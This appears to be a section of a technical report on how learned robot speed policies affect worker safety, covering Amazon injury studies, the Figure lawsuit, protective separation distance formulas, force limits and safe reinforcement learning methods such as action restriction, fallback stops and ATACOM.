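Injury records cover real workplaces, but they combine the effects of everything that changes when robots arrive. In *Lucy and the Chocolate Factory*, Burtch, Greenwood and Ravindran (2025) found that warehouse robots were associated with 40% fewer severe injuries and 77% more non-severe ones. An earlier version of their study used yearly records from 141 Amazon fulfilment centres between 2016 and 2020.

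Severe injuries, such as broken bones, cause people to miss work, according to George Mason University's *Warehouse automation hasn’t made workers safer* (2025). Non-severe ones, such as sprains and repetitive strain, often lead to lighter duties but no missed days. The increase in non-severe injuries was especially large during busy periods such as Amazon's Prime Day sale and the winter holidays.

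Burtch and colleagues attribute at least part of this increase to a faster pace of work. The timing supports this explanation, because a warehouse has much the same robots in quiet and busy months, while the pace changes a great deal. The evidence isn't conclusive, since busy periods may also bring longer shifts and less experienced staff.

Other injury counts conflict. The news organisation Reveal found that the rate of serious injuries between 2016 and 2019 was 50% higher at Amazon warehouses with robots than at those without, according to the technology site Engadget. The Strategic Organizing Center, a coalition of unions, put the 2019 rate at robotic sites at 7.9 serious injuries per 100 workers, more than 54% above the rate at other sites, according to the labour-law blog OnLabor. But Amazon reported that its robotic sites had lower rates of both recordable and lost-time incidents in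 2022.

Different definitions of "serious" injury may explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a quarter of the injuries at a conventional warehouse are severe. If severe injuries fall by 40% and the rest rise by 77%, the total rises by 48%. A count that treats light-duty injuries as serious could therefore show a large increase even where fewer people miss work.

Amazon's figures are harder to reconcile with the study, although they cover a later year. Amazon and the union coalition also both have a stake in the answer. The academic study is the most useful of these sources because it separates the two kinds of injury and investigates why one rose while the other fell.

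None of these counts covers arms that tune their own speed. According to George Mason University, the robots mainly relieved people of heavy lifting and long walks. The findings are relevant to learned speeds because they suggest that a robot can contribute to an injury without touching anyone.

### How a faster robot can hurry people

In Amazon's stowing system, described earlier, one person inspects goods and feeds three robot cells. If each cell needs a new item every 12 seconds, the person has 4 seconds per item and handles 900 an hour. A learned speed setting that cut each cell's time by 20% would leave the person 3.2 seconds per item, or 1,125 items an hour.

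A buffer of waiting items would absorb a short burst, but not a permanent difference in pace. The operator would have to add a person, let the robots wait, or expect the same person to work faster. Only the last option raises output without an obvious extra cost, and none of the training rewards described earlier includes a term for the strain on that person.

Faster picking also puts pressure on technicians. Even if the arm still drops 1 item in 100, when it goes from 600 to 900 picks an hour they have to clear nine items an hour instead of six, and more output is lost with each stop.

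Workers' accounts are consistent with these findings. The team that studied injuries also analysed thousands of online posts by Amazon warehouse workers. People at robotic sites found the work less exhausting, but some reported that managers expected two to three times as many picks from them as from workers elsewhere. The job also became more repetitive, which left some burned out and others struggling to pay attention. People who post online may not be typical, so these accounts are better evidence of how the pressure works than of how common it is.

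Leif Jentoft, a co-founder of RightHand Robotics, which makes a picking arm, sees a different cause. He told the trade publication Supply Chain Dive that the pressure comes from the demand for fast delivery. He thinks robots can meet that demand without putting the pressure on workers. Jentoft has a product to sell, but his argument is sound where the arm takes over a whole task and exchanges goods only with other machines. It is much weaker where a person still feeds the arm or packs what it picks, because the warehouse operator decides whether a faster robot also means a higher quota for that person.

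### The lawsuit against Figure

A lawsuit has drawn attention to the force a fast robot can deliver. Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025) reports that Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company in a federal court in California on 21 November 2025, claiming it fired him for raising concerns about its humanoid robots.

Gizmodo's *You Must Read This Riveting Whistleblower Lawsuit About Allegedly Dangerous Robots* describes a complaint alleging that the robot moved "at super-human speed" in impact tests in July 2025 and produced a force twenty times the threshold of pain. Gruendel calculated that this was more than twice the force needed to fracture an adult's skull. The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot punched a refrigerator, narrowly missing an employee and leaving a quarter-inch-deep gash in the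 steel door.

According to *‘Skull-Cracking Force’* (2025), a blog post about the case, Gruendel also alleges that employees stood close to the robots without the required barriers, training or reliable emergency stops. The post dates the dismissal to 2 September 2025.

A Figure spokesperson told CNBC that the company dismissed Gruendel for poor performance, and called the allegations "falsehoods that Figure will thoroughly discredit in court". No ruling or settlement appears to have become public by early December 2026, so the claims remain unproven. The OECD's incident monitor has an entry on the case, *Lawsuit Alleges Figure AI's Humanoid Robots Pose Lethal Safety Risks* (2025), but it is an AI-generated summary of the same allegations and doesn't confirm them.

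Even if every allegation were true, the impact test would show what the robot can do at a given speed, not that its software would choose that speed in a warehouse. The published accounts describe the refrigerator incident as a malfunction and don't connect it or the test to Sport Mode.

Impact tests like this are still needed to set a speed limit. In the simplest model, the tissue acts as a spring, and the moving part of the robot has a fixed effective mass. The peak force is then

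peak force = speed × √(stiffness × mass)

In this model, a robot that hits with twenty times the force of the pain threshold would have to slow to one twentieth of its speed to bring the force down to that threshold. Real bodies are more complicated, and the limits differ by body part. But if the measured force were anywhere near the alleged one, a modest reduction in speed would not make such contact acceptable.

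### Tracing an incident to a chosen speed

None of the studies, news reports or legal claims above traces an injury to a speed that a robot's own software selected. This is weak evidence that such injuries don't happen. Yearly injury totals for a warehouse don't record how fast a particular arm was moving. The older accident studies that OSHA cites focus on what people were doing at the time, such as programming or maintenance. Gruendel alleges that Figure had no system for tracking near misses.

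To make the connection, an investigator would need a log of the speed the software requested, the speed the arm reached, and the sensor readings behind the choice, as well as the exact version of the speed policy in use at the time. If the operator has since retrained the policy and kept no copy of the old version, nobody can check what that version would have done with the same readings.

Even a complete log would show only that the arm was moving fast when the person was injured. To find out whether the change in speed contributed, an investigator would have to replay the event at the previously approved speed, in simulation or with a dummy. The change contributed if the arm would have stopped in time at that speed. If it would have hit the person just as hard, the cause lies elsewhere, perhaps in a missing barrier or a failed sensor.

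## Keeping distance from people when the robot's speed changes

Whether an arm stops before it reaches a person depends on the arm's speed, its brakes, the delay before it reacts, and how fast the person is walking. Speed and separation monitoring (SSM) combines these into one length, the protective separation distance. *Safe physical HRI* (2019) describes this as the shortest permissible distance between any person in the shared space and any hazardous moving part of the robot. It may therefore have to be measured from an elbow, or from a long box hanging from the suction cups, instead of from the gripper.

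Many cells enforce the distance with a laser scanner that monitors an area of floor around the robot, called the protective field. A person who steps into the field triggers a protective stop. An engineer sizes the field at commissioning for one maximum speed. If software later raises that maximum, the field can become too small with no visible change in the cell.

### The distance, term by term

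Bajrami, Nataraj and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells*, a study from the Fraunhofer IPA research institute in Stuttgart, give the requirement for the field's radius *R* as

*R* ≥ *v*·*t*ᵣ + *v*ₕ·(*t*ᵣ + *v*/*a*) + *v*²/(2*a*) + *C*

The formula assumes that the arm and the person are heading straight for each other. During the reaction time *t*ᵣ, the scanner detects the person, the control computer responds and the brakes engage. The arm keeps moving at speed *v* during this time and gets *v*·*t*ᵣ closer. It then brakes at a constant deceleration *a*, which takes *v*/*a* seconds. Its average speed while braking is half of *v*, so it covers another *v*²/(2*a*). The person walks at *v*ₕ the whole time. *C* is an allowance for the scanner's measurement error and for how far part of a body can get into the field before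 the scanner detects it.

The table uses illustrative values of 0.15 seconds for reaction time, 1.6 m/s for walking speed, 2.5 m/s² for deceleration and 0.25 m for the allowance.

| Part of the distance | Arm at 1.0 m/s | Arm at 1.5 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Arm moves during the reaction time | 0.15 m | 0.225 m |
| Person walks during the reaction time | 0.24 m | 0.24 m |
| Person walks while the arm brakes | 0.64 m | 0.96 m |
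| Arm moves while braking | 0.20 m | 0.45 m |
| Allowance *C* | 0.25 m | 0.25 m |
| Total | 1.48 m | 2.125 m |

Half of the increase is the distance a person can walk in the extra 0.2 seconds the faster arm takes to brake. An engineer who allowed only for the arm's longer stopping distance would miss this. A semicircular field with the larger radius also covers about twice the floor area.

Safety standards prescribe the walking speed of 1.6 m/s. According to *Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* (2021), it applies when the system doesn't measure the person's speed. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) gives 2.0 m/s for a reaching hand or arm, which would raise the distance at a robot speed of 1.0 m/s from 1.48 to 1.70 m.

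### Matching the speed cap to the field

A scanner field set for 1.0 m/s is 64.5 cm too small at 1.5 m/s. If a person walks into it at the worst moment and the error uses up all of *C*, the arm and the person collide about 0.4 seconds after the scanner should have reacted, with the arm still moving at 0.8 m/s. Until that happens, the cell just picks faster, so nobody could detect the problem from its throughput or the learner's reward.

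To prevent this, an engineer can solve the formula for the speed. *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* (2025) gives the result, which in the notation used here is

*v*max = √(*v*ₕ² + (*a*·*t*ᵣ)² + 2*a*·(*R* − *C*)) − *a*·*t*ᵣ − *v*ₕ

For a field of 1.48 m this comes to 1.0 m/s, as it should. The engineer enters that value in a safety-rated function, which checks the arm's actual speed and stops the arm if it goes faster. A learned speed policy can then request any speed it likes, but it cannot make the arm outrun the field. (Software can also apply the distance rule continuously, for instance through a control barrier function, as in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions* (2026).)

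Commercial arms already have such functions. The robot manual page *Safe Stopping Distance* on ManualsLib explains that a lower monitored speed shortens the maximum stopping distance, even if the arm loses power. The engineer can also set the limit separately for each direction, so if fences protect three sides of the cell, the arm has to slow down only when it moves towards the open side.

*Effect of Active and Passive Protective Soft Skins on Collision Forces* (2022) lists the presets for the UR10e, a widely used arm. Each preset limits the tool's speed and the time and distance the arm can take to stop. One allows 0.75 m/s, 0.3 seconds and 0.3 m, while the least restrictive allows 5 m/s, 1 second and 2 m. If a person walks toward the arm at 1.6 m/s and the arm takes 4 milliseconds to react, the slower preset needs a separation of 0.79 m and the faster one 3.63 m, before any allowance for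 the sensor.

*Proximity Perception in Human-Centered Robotics* gives a distance of only 0.24 m for the same arm at 5 m/s, because it assumes that the arm stops within 100 milliseconds and 50 mm. But an arm that slows evenly from 5 m/s to a standstill in 100 milliseconds travels 250 mm, not the assumed 50 mm. The example shows the risk of taking the speed from one setting and the stopping distance from another.

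Slowing the arm by a percentage causes a similar problem. In the cells that Bajrami and colleagues studied, a warning field surrounds the protective field. As a person crosses the warning field towards the robot, the arm's speed falls linearly from its nominal value to zero. When the person is halfway across, an arm with a nominal speed of 1.0 m/s moves at 0.5 m/s. Raising the nominal speed to 1.5 m/s increases this to 0.75 m/s. The speed cap therefore has to be in metres per second.

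An operator can still use a higher speed when nobody is near. For example, the arm might run at 1.5 m/s while the area is clear and slow to 1.0 m/s when someone approaches. It needs 0.35 seconds to react and slow down, and in that time the arm and the person close a gap of just over 1 m. The outer field must therefore reach about 2.5 m for the arm to slow to 1.0 m/s before the person reaches the inner field at 1.48 m.

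Software that steers the arm away from people does not replace the cap. In *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace*, Zhang, Faris and colleagues (2026) used simulated springs to push an arm away from a person's hand while the person placed blocks. They calculated a required distance of 35 cm. Across five versions of the controller, the average closest approach was between 20 and 30 cm, and the arm spent an average of 0.5 to 4.6 seconds per run inside the required distance.

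The required distance was lenient too, since it assumed the person moved at 0.8 m/s. At 1.6 m/s, it would have been 0.53 m. The assumed reaction time of 0.08 seconds was also shorter than the 0.1 seconds between the camera's readings of the hand. Stronger springs with a longer range reduced the time spent too close, so this kind of control can make protective stops rarer, but it can't guarantee the distance.

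### When the arm brakes worse than it did in testing

A speed cap protects people only if the arm brakes as hard as the calculation assumes. If the deceleration in the first example is 2.0 m/s² instead of 2.5, the required distance at 1.0 m/s rises to 1.69 m, so the field is 21 cm too small. A function that monitors only speed will not react, because the speed hasn't changed. To keep the 1.48 m field, the engineer would have to lower the cap to 0.85 m/s.

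Several small changes in a robot's performance can add up to a large increase in the distance it must keep from people. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that moves at 1.0 m/s and needs a separation of 1.90 m. If its deceleration falls from 2.0 to 1.2 m/s², its reaction time grows by 60 milliseconds and its sensing uncertainty grows by 10 cm, the required separation becomes 2.86 m. The weaker braking accounts for 70 of the extra 96 cm. A person standing 2.0 m away, which was far enough before the changes, would then be 86 cm too close.

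Yang and colleagues report that a robot's deceleration and reaction time change in service with factors such as heat, payload, floor surface, wear and dirty sensors. They recommend using a lower bound on deceleration and an upper bound on reaction time in the formula, then checking both against measurements from the working robot.

A robot's actual stopping time and distance may differ from the manufacturer's figures. Yaskawa's *Stopping Angle And Time At The Emergency Stop* gives values for 33%, 66% and 100% of the maximum payload and reach, but warns that the actual overrun may differ. It also says that brake wear depends partly on how many emergency stops the arm has made, and that operators should check the stopping path once a year. The manual page *Robot stopping distances and times*, on ManualsLib, says the published figures come from moving one axis at a time, and that stopping can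 take longer when several axes move together.

Learned motions usually move several axes together. A retrained policy might also stretch the arm further or carry a heavy item faster than any motion in the original test. It's better to measure the stopping distance for the worst combination that the safety functions allow (full payload, full reach and the capped speed on several axes) and size the field for that distance, because measuring every new motion is impractical if motions vary from pick to pick.

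Keeping a safe distance is harder with humanoid robots because the whole machine can walk towards the person. Their stopping time also depends on how the robot balances and where it is in its stride, according to *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*. The study uses the longest stopping time measured and restricts the robot's route and speed, but doesn't call the resulting distance certified. The 2024 edition of ISO 13855, the standard for positioning safeguards, now requires the distance calculation to include how far the danger point moves after a person trips the safeguard, according to Pilz's *Safety standard EN ISO 13855 for the positioning of safeguards*. It also covers mobile machines that people may approach from an unknown direction, according to BSI's *Safety of machinery positioning of safeguards* (2024).

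### Limiting the force of contact

Because power and force limiting (PFL) permits gentle contact, a person can come closer to the robot than under SSM. Speed determines how much energy the contact has to absorb. If the moving part of the robot has mass *m*ᵣ and the body part has mass *m*ₕ, the energy that goes into squeezing the tissue is

*E* = ½·*μ*·*v*², where 1/*μ* = 1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ

In the spring model of tissue used earlier, a body part of stiffness *k* absorbs *F*²/(2*k*) by the time the force reaches *F*. Setting the two equal gives the speed limit that *Reactive and Safety-Aware Path Replanning for Collaborative Applications* uses:

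*v*max = (*F*max/√*k*)·√(1/*m*ᵣ + 1/*m*ₕ)

For example, if the robot's moving mass is 6 kg, the body part's mass is 3 kg, the stiffness is 45,000 N/m and the force limit is 150 newtons, the arm may move at up to 0.5 m/s. At 0.75 m/s, the energy is 2.25 times as high, rising from 0.25 to 0.56 joules, and the peak force rises to 225 newtons, 50% above the limit.

A heavier item lowers the permitted speed only slightly if the body part can move out of the way. Raising the moving mass from 6 to 9 kg lowers the speed from 0.50 to 0.47 m/s. If the robot traps a hand against a table, the hand can't move away, and the permitted speed for 150 newtons in the same model falls to 0.29 m/s. The standard likewise distinguishes quasi-static contact, which clamps a body part, from transient contact, which only pushes it, according to the machine-safety company IBF Solutions.

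*Safety-aware time-optimal motion planning with uncertain human state estimation* (2022) points out that the limit also depends on the shape of whatever touches the person. In a picking cell, this is often the item the robot is carrying. A force of 150 newtons spread over 10 cm² of soft packaging gives a pressure of 15 newtons per cm². The same force on 1 cm² at the corner of a rigid box gives ten times that pressure. A speed that is acceptable for an empty gripper or a bag of clothes may therefore be too high for a box.

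A supposedly safe type of arm doesn't by itself make a robot cell safe. Hartmann and colleagues note that the 2025 edition of ISO 10218 drops the term "collaborative robot" and treats collaboration as a property of the whole application, including the item and the program. The application therefore changes when a learned speed policy alters the program or new stock brings different items.

A cell can combine the two methods. Kim, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning-augmented robotic automation for real-world manufacturing*, tested an unfenced two-armed robot that inserts and solders cables on a working motor production line, partly with learned controllers. The robot slowed to below conservative PFL limits when something entered an outer zone and made a protective stop when something entered an inner zone. It made 108 motors in about 5 hours 10 minutes, 8% longer than 108 cycles would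 have taken without safety pauses and slowdowns.

That is a small loss for working without a fence, though each cycle took over two and a half minutes and a worker had to load or unload only every 12 to 15 minutes. A picking arm with people constantly beside it would lose more. The zones in this cell also relied on a neural network to find obstacles in the scanner's data, so the slowdown was only as reliable as that network.

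### Choosing the size of the field from data

A field sized for a fast arm can stop the robot whenever somebody walks past. Bajrami and colleagues looked for a better compromise by recording where people go, using a depth camera in working cells at two companies. Software located each person's joints in the image, used them to track the person's position on the floor, and classified the person as working at the cell or just passing.

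After several shifts, the positions formed an occupancy heatmap, a floor plan showing how often people were in each place. In both cells, people mostly stayed in a compact area in front of the robot's fixture and rarely entered large parts of the safety zone.

The software then chose a field as follows:

1. It took a small number of candidate fields that would fit the cell's layout.
2. For each one, it solved the distance formula to find the highest permitted speed.
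3. It replayed the recorded walking routes and counted the protective stops that each field would have caused.
4. It recommended the field with the lowest cost in lost time.

The cost is

cost = *c*ₛ·*λ* + *c*ₚ·(1 − *v*/*v*nom)

Here *λ* is the rate of protective stops and *c*ₛ is the time lost per stop, including restarting. The second term is the penalty for running at the permitted speed *v* instead of the nominal speed *v*nom, weighted by *c*ₚ. A larger field allows a higher speed but causes more stops.

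For one of the two cells, the software recommended reducing the safety distance from 1.744 to 1.435 m. Bajrami and colleagues don't publish the speeds, but under the illustrative values used above, the robot could move at 1.21 m/s with the larger field and 0.96 m/s with the smaller one, which is 21% slower. In a hypothetical example, each stop wastes 15 seconds, and each 1% reduction in speed wastes 10 seconds an hour. Beside a busy aisle, the larger field might cause 30 stops an hour and the smaller one 10. The total losses would be 450 and 358 seconds an hour, so the smaller field is better. Beside a quiet aisle, with 12 stops an hour against 4, the losses would be 180 and 268 seconds, so the larger field is better.

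Output rose by an average of 9% across the two cells over the test period. This result is encouraging because it comes from real production, but the evidence is thin. Confidentiality agreements kept most of the data private, and the study reports no comparison with similar cells that kept their old fields. Bajrami and colleagues call the figures indicative. They also mention a laboratory method that resizes the zone continuously. It cut task time by up to 26.5%, but it assumed near-perfect knowledge of where the person was.

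The system only makes recommendations. A safety engineer reviews each one and puts it through the usual acceptance procedure before anyone changes the scanner. The camera has no connection to the robot's motion control or its safety circuit, so a tracking error cannot directly disable a stop. The companies required this separation before allowing the camera into a working cell.

Despite the gain in output, the researchers couldn't find a third company to take part. Firms worried about data protection and were reluctant to change a safety concept that had already passed its tests, because any change requires a new risk assessment. Bajrami and colleagues conclude that the method would be most useful at the planning stage, before a cell has an approved field.

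### Whether rare presence justifies a smaller field

A protective field exists for the occasional person who walks in at the wrong moment, so the rarity of such entries is a poor reason to shrink it. The Fraunhofer method mostly avoids this mistake. It calculates the speed for each candidate field from the distance formula, assuming a person walking at 1.6 m/s, and uses the recorded routes only to estimate lost time. The smaller field still covers the worst case as long as the arm obeys its new speed cap.

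The cost function could not provide this protection by itself, because it counts a stop as lost time and has no term for injury. Without the formula in step 2, a smaller field would cause fewer stops without slowing the robot, so the cost function would be lowest with no field.

The arm therefore normally moves more slowly with the smaller field. It could brake harder instead, but in the illustrative example, keeping the speed at 1.21 m/s would mean decelerating at 3.5 m/s² rather than 2.5 m/s², which would put 40% more braking load on the item in the gripper.

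Bajrami and colleagues state that the new field stays within the separation requirement, but they don't give the reaction time, deceleration or speeds needed to check this. The study's chart of permitted speed shows both a nominal curve and an estimated one, and the optimiser used the estimate. An engineer who reviews such a recommendation should recalculate the cap from measured stopping data.

A few shifts of video cannot show how rarely people enter an area, so they don't give operators a good reason to keep the old speed with the smaller field. Rare entries do lower the expected number of injuries, because an accident would require someone to enter just as the robot moves fast towards them. But if nobody enters during ten shifts, the true rate could still be about one entry every three shifts (at 95% confidence). The people who do enter may be cleaners, visitors or technicians fetching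 a dropped item, who know the robot's routine less well or are paying attention to something else.

Workers who kept their distance to avoid stopping the robot may also walk closer once the field's boundary moves inward. The routes were recorded under the old arrangement, so this change wouldn't appear in them. It only slows the work if the formula still sets the field, but otherwise the cell's safety would depend on people continuing to walk where they used to.

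### Choosing work away from people

A robot can also lose less time to safety slowdowns by doing its jobs in a different order, without changing the field or the speed cap. Faroni, Spanò and colleagues (2025), in *Learning-Based Safety-Aware Task Scheduling for Efficient Human-Robot Collaboration*, tested this with a UR5e arm that put small boxes into four larger ones while a person packed, inspected and refilled nearby. The safety system slowed the arm in steps as the person came within 1.6, 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 m.

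The researchers first let the robot choose boxes at random for about 90 minutes. They recorded where the arm and the person were, where each was going, and how much the safety system slowed the arm. A neural network learned to predict the average slowdown over the next 14 seconds, roughly the length of one task. Then, before each task, the robot chose whichever of the four boxes had the smallest predicted slowdown.

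When the robot could always choose any of the four boxes, the average task time fell from 24.7 seconds with random choices to 18.6, a quarter less. The arm's average speed rose from 60% to 74% of nominal because it worked near the person less often. When full boxes stayed in place until all four were full, the robot had fewer choices and the time fell by 19%. Always choosing the box furthest from the person only cut the time to 24.5 seconds, because the person had often moved by the time the arm got there.

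The first comparison comes from one test of about 25 minutes per method, in which a person pressed a button at the start of each operation to signal to the software what came next. Faroni and colleagues say the approach suits structured work that people repeat in much the same way. The gain was large and also appeared in the second test, so it is probably real for this kind of station, but a warehouse aisle with unpredictable traffic would be harder.

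The main advantage is that a wrong prediction only wastes time. If the person turns round unexpectedly, the safety system still slows the arm. The method could still cause trouble because the network learns to prefer tasks with few slowdowns, which include tasks where a stack of boxes hides the person from the safety sensor. An engineer should check the sensor's coverage at every location the scheduler may choose, especially any it starts to favour.

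In *Proactive Human Avoidance in Collaborative Logistics*, a master's thesis from the same university in Milan, Marzi applied reinforcement learning to a larger version of the problem. The simulated robot filled crates while a person restocked parts and closed boxes. It could choose among several tasks, change its gripper or wait. It lost a small number of points for each second and 10 points for coming too close to the person, which also ended the training episode.

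The robot trained with a penalty for being close to the person learned to work on the opposite side of the table, and to wait when it had nothing safe to do. It averaged 0.5 safety halts per order, compared with 19.8 for a robot trained without the penalty, but the order took 26.7 minutes instead of 24.3. That is about 7.5 extra seconds for each halt avoided, which would be worthwhile only if a real halt causes more delay or damage than the simulation assumed, for example because the arm drops an item or a person has to restart it.

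The person in the simulation was also a moving block that followed a random program, and the robot received the block's next destination. A real system would have to predict where someone was going, so it would probably wait more often or cause more halts.

Both schedulers leave the arm's nominal speed unchanged, and their safety distances depend on that speed. Marzi's simulated cell allows full speed once the person is at least 1.5 m away. With the illustrative braking values used above, that distance is enough for an arm moving at about 1.0 m/s. If a speed policy made the same arm faster, the operator would need to recalculate the distance, even if the scheduler was good at keeping the robot away from people.

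## Limits built into the learning itself

A safety-rated speed cap stops the arm when it exceeds the limit, regardless of the learned policy, but a policy that keeps commanding excessive speeds will trigger repeated protective stops. Engineers can prevent many of these stops by building the limits into training. They can penalize the policy for violations, restrict the actions it can take, steer its motions along the boundary of the safe envelope, or test only settings predicted to be safe from earlier results.

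### Penalties and constrained reinforcement learning

Penalizing violations is the easiest method to set up. Kiemel and Kröger tried two kinds of penalty on the simulated arm they trained to move its joints as fast as possible. The "hard" penalty cut the reward to zero whenever a joint exceeded a position or speed limit, and the "soft" penalty began to reduce the reward at half the limit. Both penalties are soft constraints in the sense used earlier. The table compares them with the researchers' own method, which restricts the arm's actions, over 1,000 five-second motions each. Positions and speeds are multiples of the limit, and the best possible average speed was 0.92.

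| Method | Average speed | Motions that broke a limit | Highest position | Highest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted actions | 0.91 | 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Soft penalty | 0.51 | 8.0% | 1.25 | 0.90 |
| Hard penalty | 0.71 | 52.7% | 1.43 | 1.56 |

The soft penalty made the arm slow and still didn't keep it within its limits. It takes effect well inside the safe range, so it discourages the fast motion that the task rewards. Under the hard penalty, the arm lost only the reward for the moments it spent over a limit, presumably a small loss compared with the speed it gained at other times.

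Constrained reinforcement learning replaces the fixed penalty with a cap on the average cost. The engineer defines a cost, such as 1 for each dropped item, and an allowance *d*. If *R*(π) is the average total reward of a policy π and *C*(π) is its average total cost, the training problem is to

maximise *R*(π) subject to *C*(π) ≤ *d*

A common method combines the two into one score,

*R*(π) − λ·(*C*(π) − *d*)

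where the multiplier λ is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. If the measured cost is above the allowance, λ rises in proportion to the excess. If it is below, λ falls, though never below zero.

In the earlier example, the reward subtracted 1 point per second and 50 points per drop, so λ, the penalty per drop, would start at 50. Suppose the allowance is 1 drop per 100 picks and the robot drops 3. With a step size of 1,000, λ rises by 1,000 × (0.03 − 0.01) = 20 points to 70, and it keeps rising until the drop rate falls to the allowance. The engineer only has to choose an acceptable drop rate, which is much easier than choosing a penalty. But λ also falls when the robot drops fewer items than allowed, so training then favors speed, and the actual drop rate tends to rise to the allowed one.

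The cap applies only to the average. If an engineer caps the average peak contact force at 60 newtons, a policy that presses with 50 newtons in 99 contacts and 1,000 in the hundredth still meets the cap, because its average is 59.5 newtons. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on the Constraint Manifold* (Liu, Bou-Ammar and colleagues, 2024) lists variants that constrain the probability of a violation or give more weight to bad outcomes. These variants are better suited to rare, severe events.

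No version protects the robot while it is still learning. An untrained policy moves the robot more or less at random, and λ rises only after violations have raised the measured cost. Magliano, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that safety holds only in probability and after training has converged. Earlier violations do no harm in a simulator, but if a robot keeps learning in a warehouse, its policy may never converge, because the goods and suction cups keep changing.

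Constrained reinforcement learning therefore suits quantities that add up over many picks, such as dropped T-shirts, energy use or gearbox wear, where exceeding the limit once does little harm, but it is unsuitable for limits that protect people.

### Accelerations that leave room to stop

The restricted-action method in the table is the mapping described earlier, in which the network's output *m*, between −1 and 1, selects a point in each joint's safe range. As a formula, the joint's acceleration is

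*a* = *a*min + ½·(1 + *m*)·(*a*max − *a*min)

If the safe range runs from −4 to 2 rad/s², an output of 0 gives −1 rad/s² and an output of 1 gives 2 rad/s².

Finding the range is difficult because checking only the next step is not enough. Suppose a joint turns at 1 rad/s, can brake at no more than 5 rad/s², and is 0.12 rad from its end position. The network issues a new command every 0.1 seconds. If the joint keeps its speed for one step, it moves 0.1 rad and is still short of the end position, so a one-step check passes. But it then has 0.02 rad left and needs 0.1 rad to stop. Even at full braking, it will reach the end position at about 0.9 rad/s.

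Kiemel and Kröger instead calculate the highest acceleration after which the joint can still brake to a stop exactly at its end position. The calculation includes the jerk limit, which delays full braking, and the fixed interval between decisions. They do the same for each of the other limits and use the smallest result. This way, at least one acceleration is still permitted at every later step.

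The interval between decisions matters. Reflexxes, a motion library for industrial robots, assumes acceleration can change at any moment. At 300 decisions per second, it produced almost the same motion as the new method, but at 10 per second, which is closer to the pace of many learned policies, its motion exceeded both the position and speed limits.

Calculating the range takes only about 0.1 milliseconds per joint for each decision. However, the guarantee does not cover whatever the arm is carrying. In another simulated task, the arm followed a path while balancing a ball on a plate. A policy that made 20 decisions per second lost the ball in 1.4% of runs, and one that made 240 lost it in 64.2%, even though the same method limited the joints in both cases.

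### A stop checked in advance

Software can check joint limits one joint at a time, but collisions and torque depend on all the joints together. Kiemel and Kröger (2022), in *Learning Collision-free and Torque-limited Robot Trajectories based on Alternative Safe Behaviors*, handle these with a fallback manoeuvre. Their network decides ten times per second, and each cycle works like this:

1. The network proposes an acceleration for every joint, within the safe range.
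2. Software adds a braking motion that would bring the arm to a full stop.
3. A physics simulator runs the proposed step and the braking motion, and checks both for collisions and excessive torque.
4. If the check passes, the arm carries out the proposed step and the software stores the braking motion. If it fails, the arm follows the braking motion stored earlier.

Because the stored stop has already passed the check, an arm that starts from a safe standstill always has a safe way to stop.

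The researchers tested this on a simulated two-armed humanoid that reached for as many target points as it could in eight seconds. Without the fallback, the robot reached 18.6 targets on average but had a collision in 64.8% of runs. Adding the fallback after training prevented all collisions but cut the number of targets by about 20%, to 14.9, because it took over in 23% of steps. When the researchers trained the network with the fallback in place and based the reward on the commanded motion, the robot reached 17.6 targets, about 5% fewer than without the fallback, and the fallback took over in 7% of steps.

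Researchers lowered one industrial arm's torque limits by 40%. The arm exceeded these limits in 52.3% of runs without a torque check and in none with it, but it reached 8% fewer targets with the check. Two arms working side by side reached 27% fewer, though in both cases the researchers added the check only after training.

These zeros are weaker evidence than they look, because the same physics simulator checked the motions and judged the results. The software was set to keep parts at least 1 cm apart, but on a simulated four-armed robot the closest approach was 0.19 cm, because the simulator checked for collisions only 100 times per second and the arms didn't follow their commands exactly. Four fifths of the margin was lost before any real-world error was added. Kiemel and Kröger recommend a larger safety distance to compensate. They also ran the method on a real arm, which braked in time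 after they turned a monitor into its path.

The method is hard to apply in a picking cell mainly because it assumes that obstacles stay still and have known shapes and positions. A heap of parcels changes after every pick, and each item in the gripper changes the shape of the moving part. A stored stop could also throw the item off the suction cup. The researchers note that the simulator can check other limits in the same way, including contact force, so an engineer could add a grip limit.

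Kiemel's *Online Generation of Safely Executable Robot Trajectories Using Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the idea to moving obstacles. Reinforcement learning trains the fallback itself, so the robot can dodge as well as brake, and another network estimates the risk of each proposed action. The method reduced collisions but did not eliminate them, so it could not replace the separation distance near people.

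### Moving along the boundary

ATACOM, short for "acting on the tangent space of the constraint manifold", builds a different kind of safe action space. Liu and colleagues write each limit as *k*(*s*) ≤ 0, where *s* is the state of the robot and its surroundings. For a wall, *k* could be minus the distance to it. They then add a slack variable μ, which is the margin that remains, so that

*k*(*s*) + μ = 0

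The combinations of state and margin that satisfy this equation form a surface called the constraint manifold. The software converts the network's output into a motion tangent to that surface, so the equation stays true and the margin shrinks more and more slowly as it approaches zero.

A robot moving straight towards a wall shows the effect. If the robot follows speed commands directly, it receives the fraction

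α/√(1 + α²), with α = e^(*c*·μ) − 1

of the commanded speed, where *c* sets how late the slowdown begins. With *c* = 10 per metre, a robot 50 cm from the wall receives practically the full command. At 10 cm it receives 86%, at 2 cm 22%, and at the wall nothing. A larger *c* lets the robot stay fast for longer, but then the software has to update the motion more often.

In general, the safe command has three parts. The first offsets any motion that would bring the robot closer to a limit even if the robot did nothing, such as an obstacle approaching. The second pulls the robot back if it has crossed a limit, and the third is the network's converted output. Liu and colleagues prove that a robot with this controller stays within its limits if the model is exact, control is continuous, and some permitted action always exists. If the model's error is bounded, the violations are bounded too.

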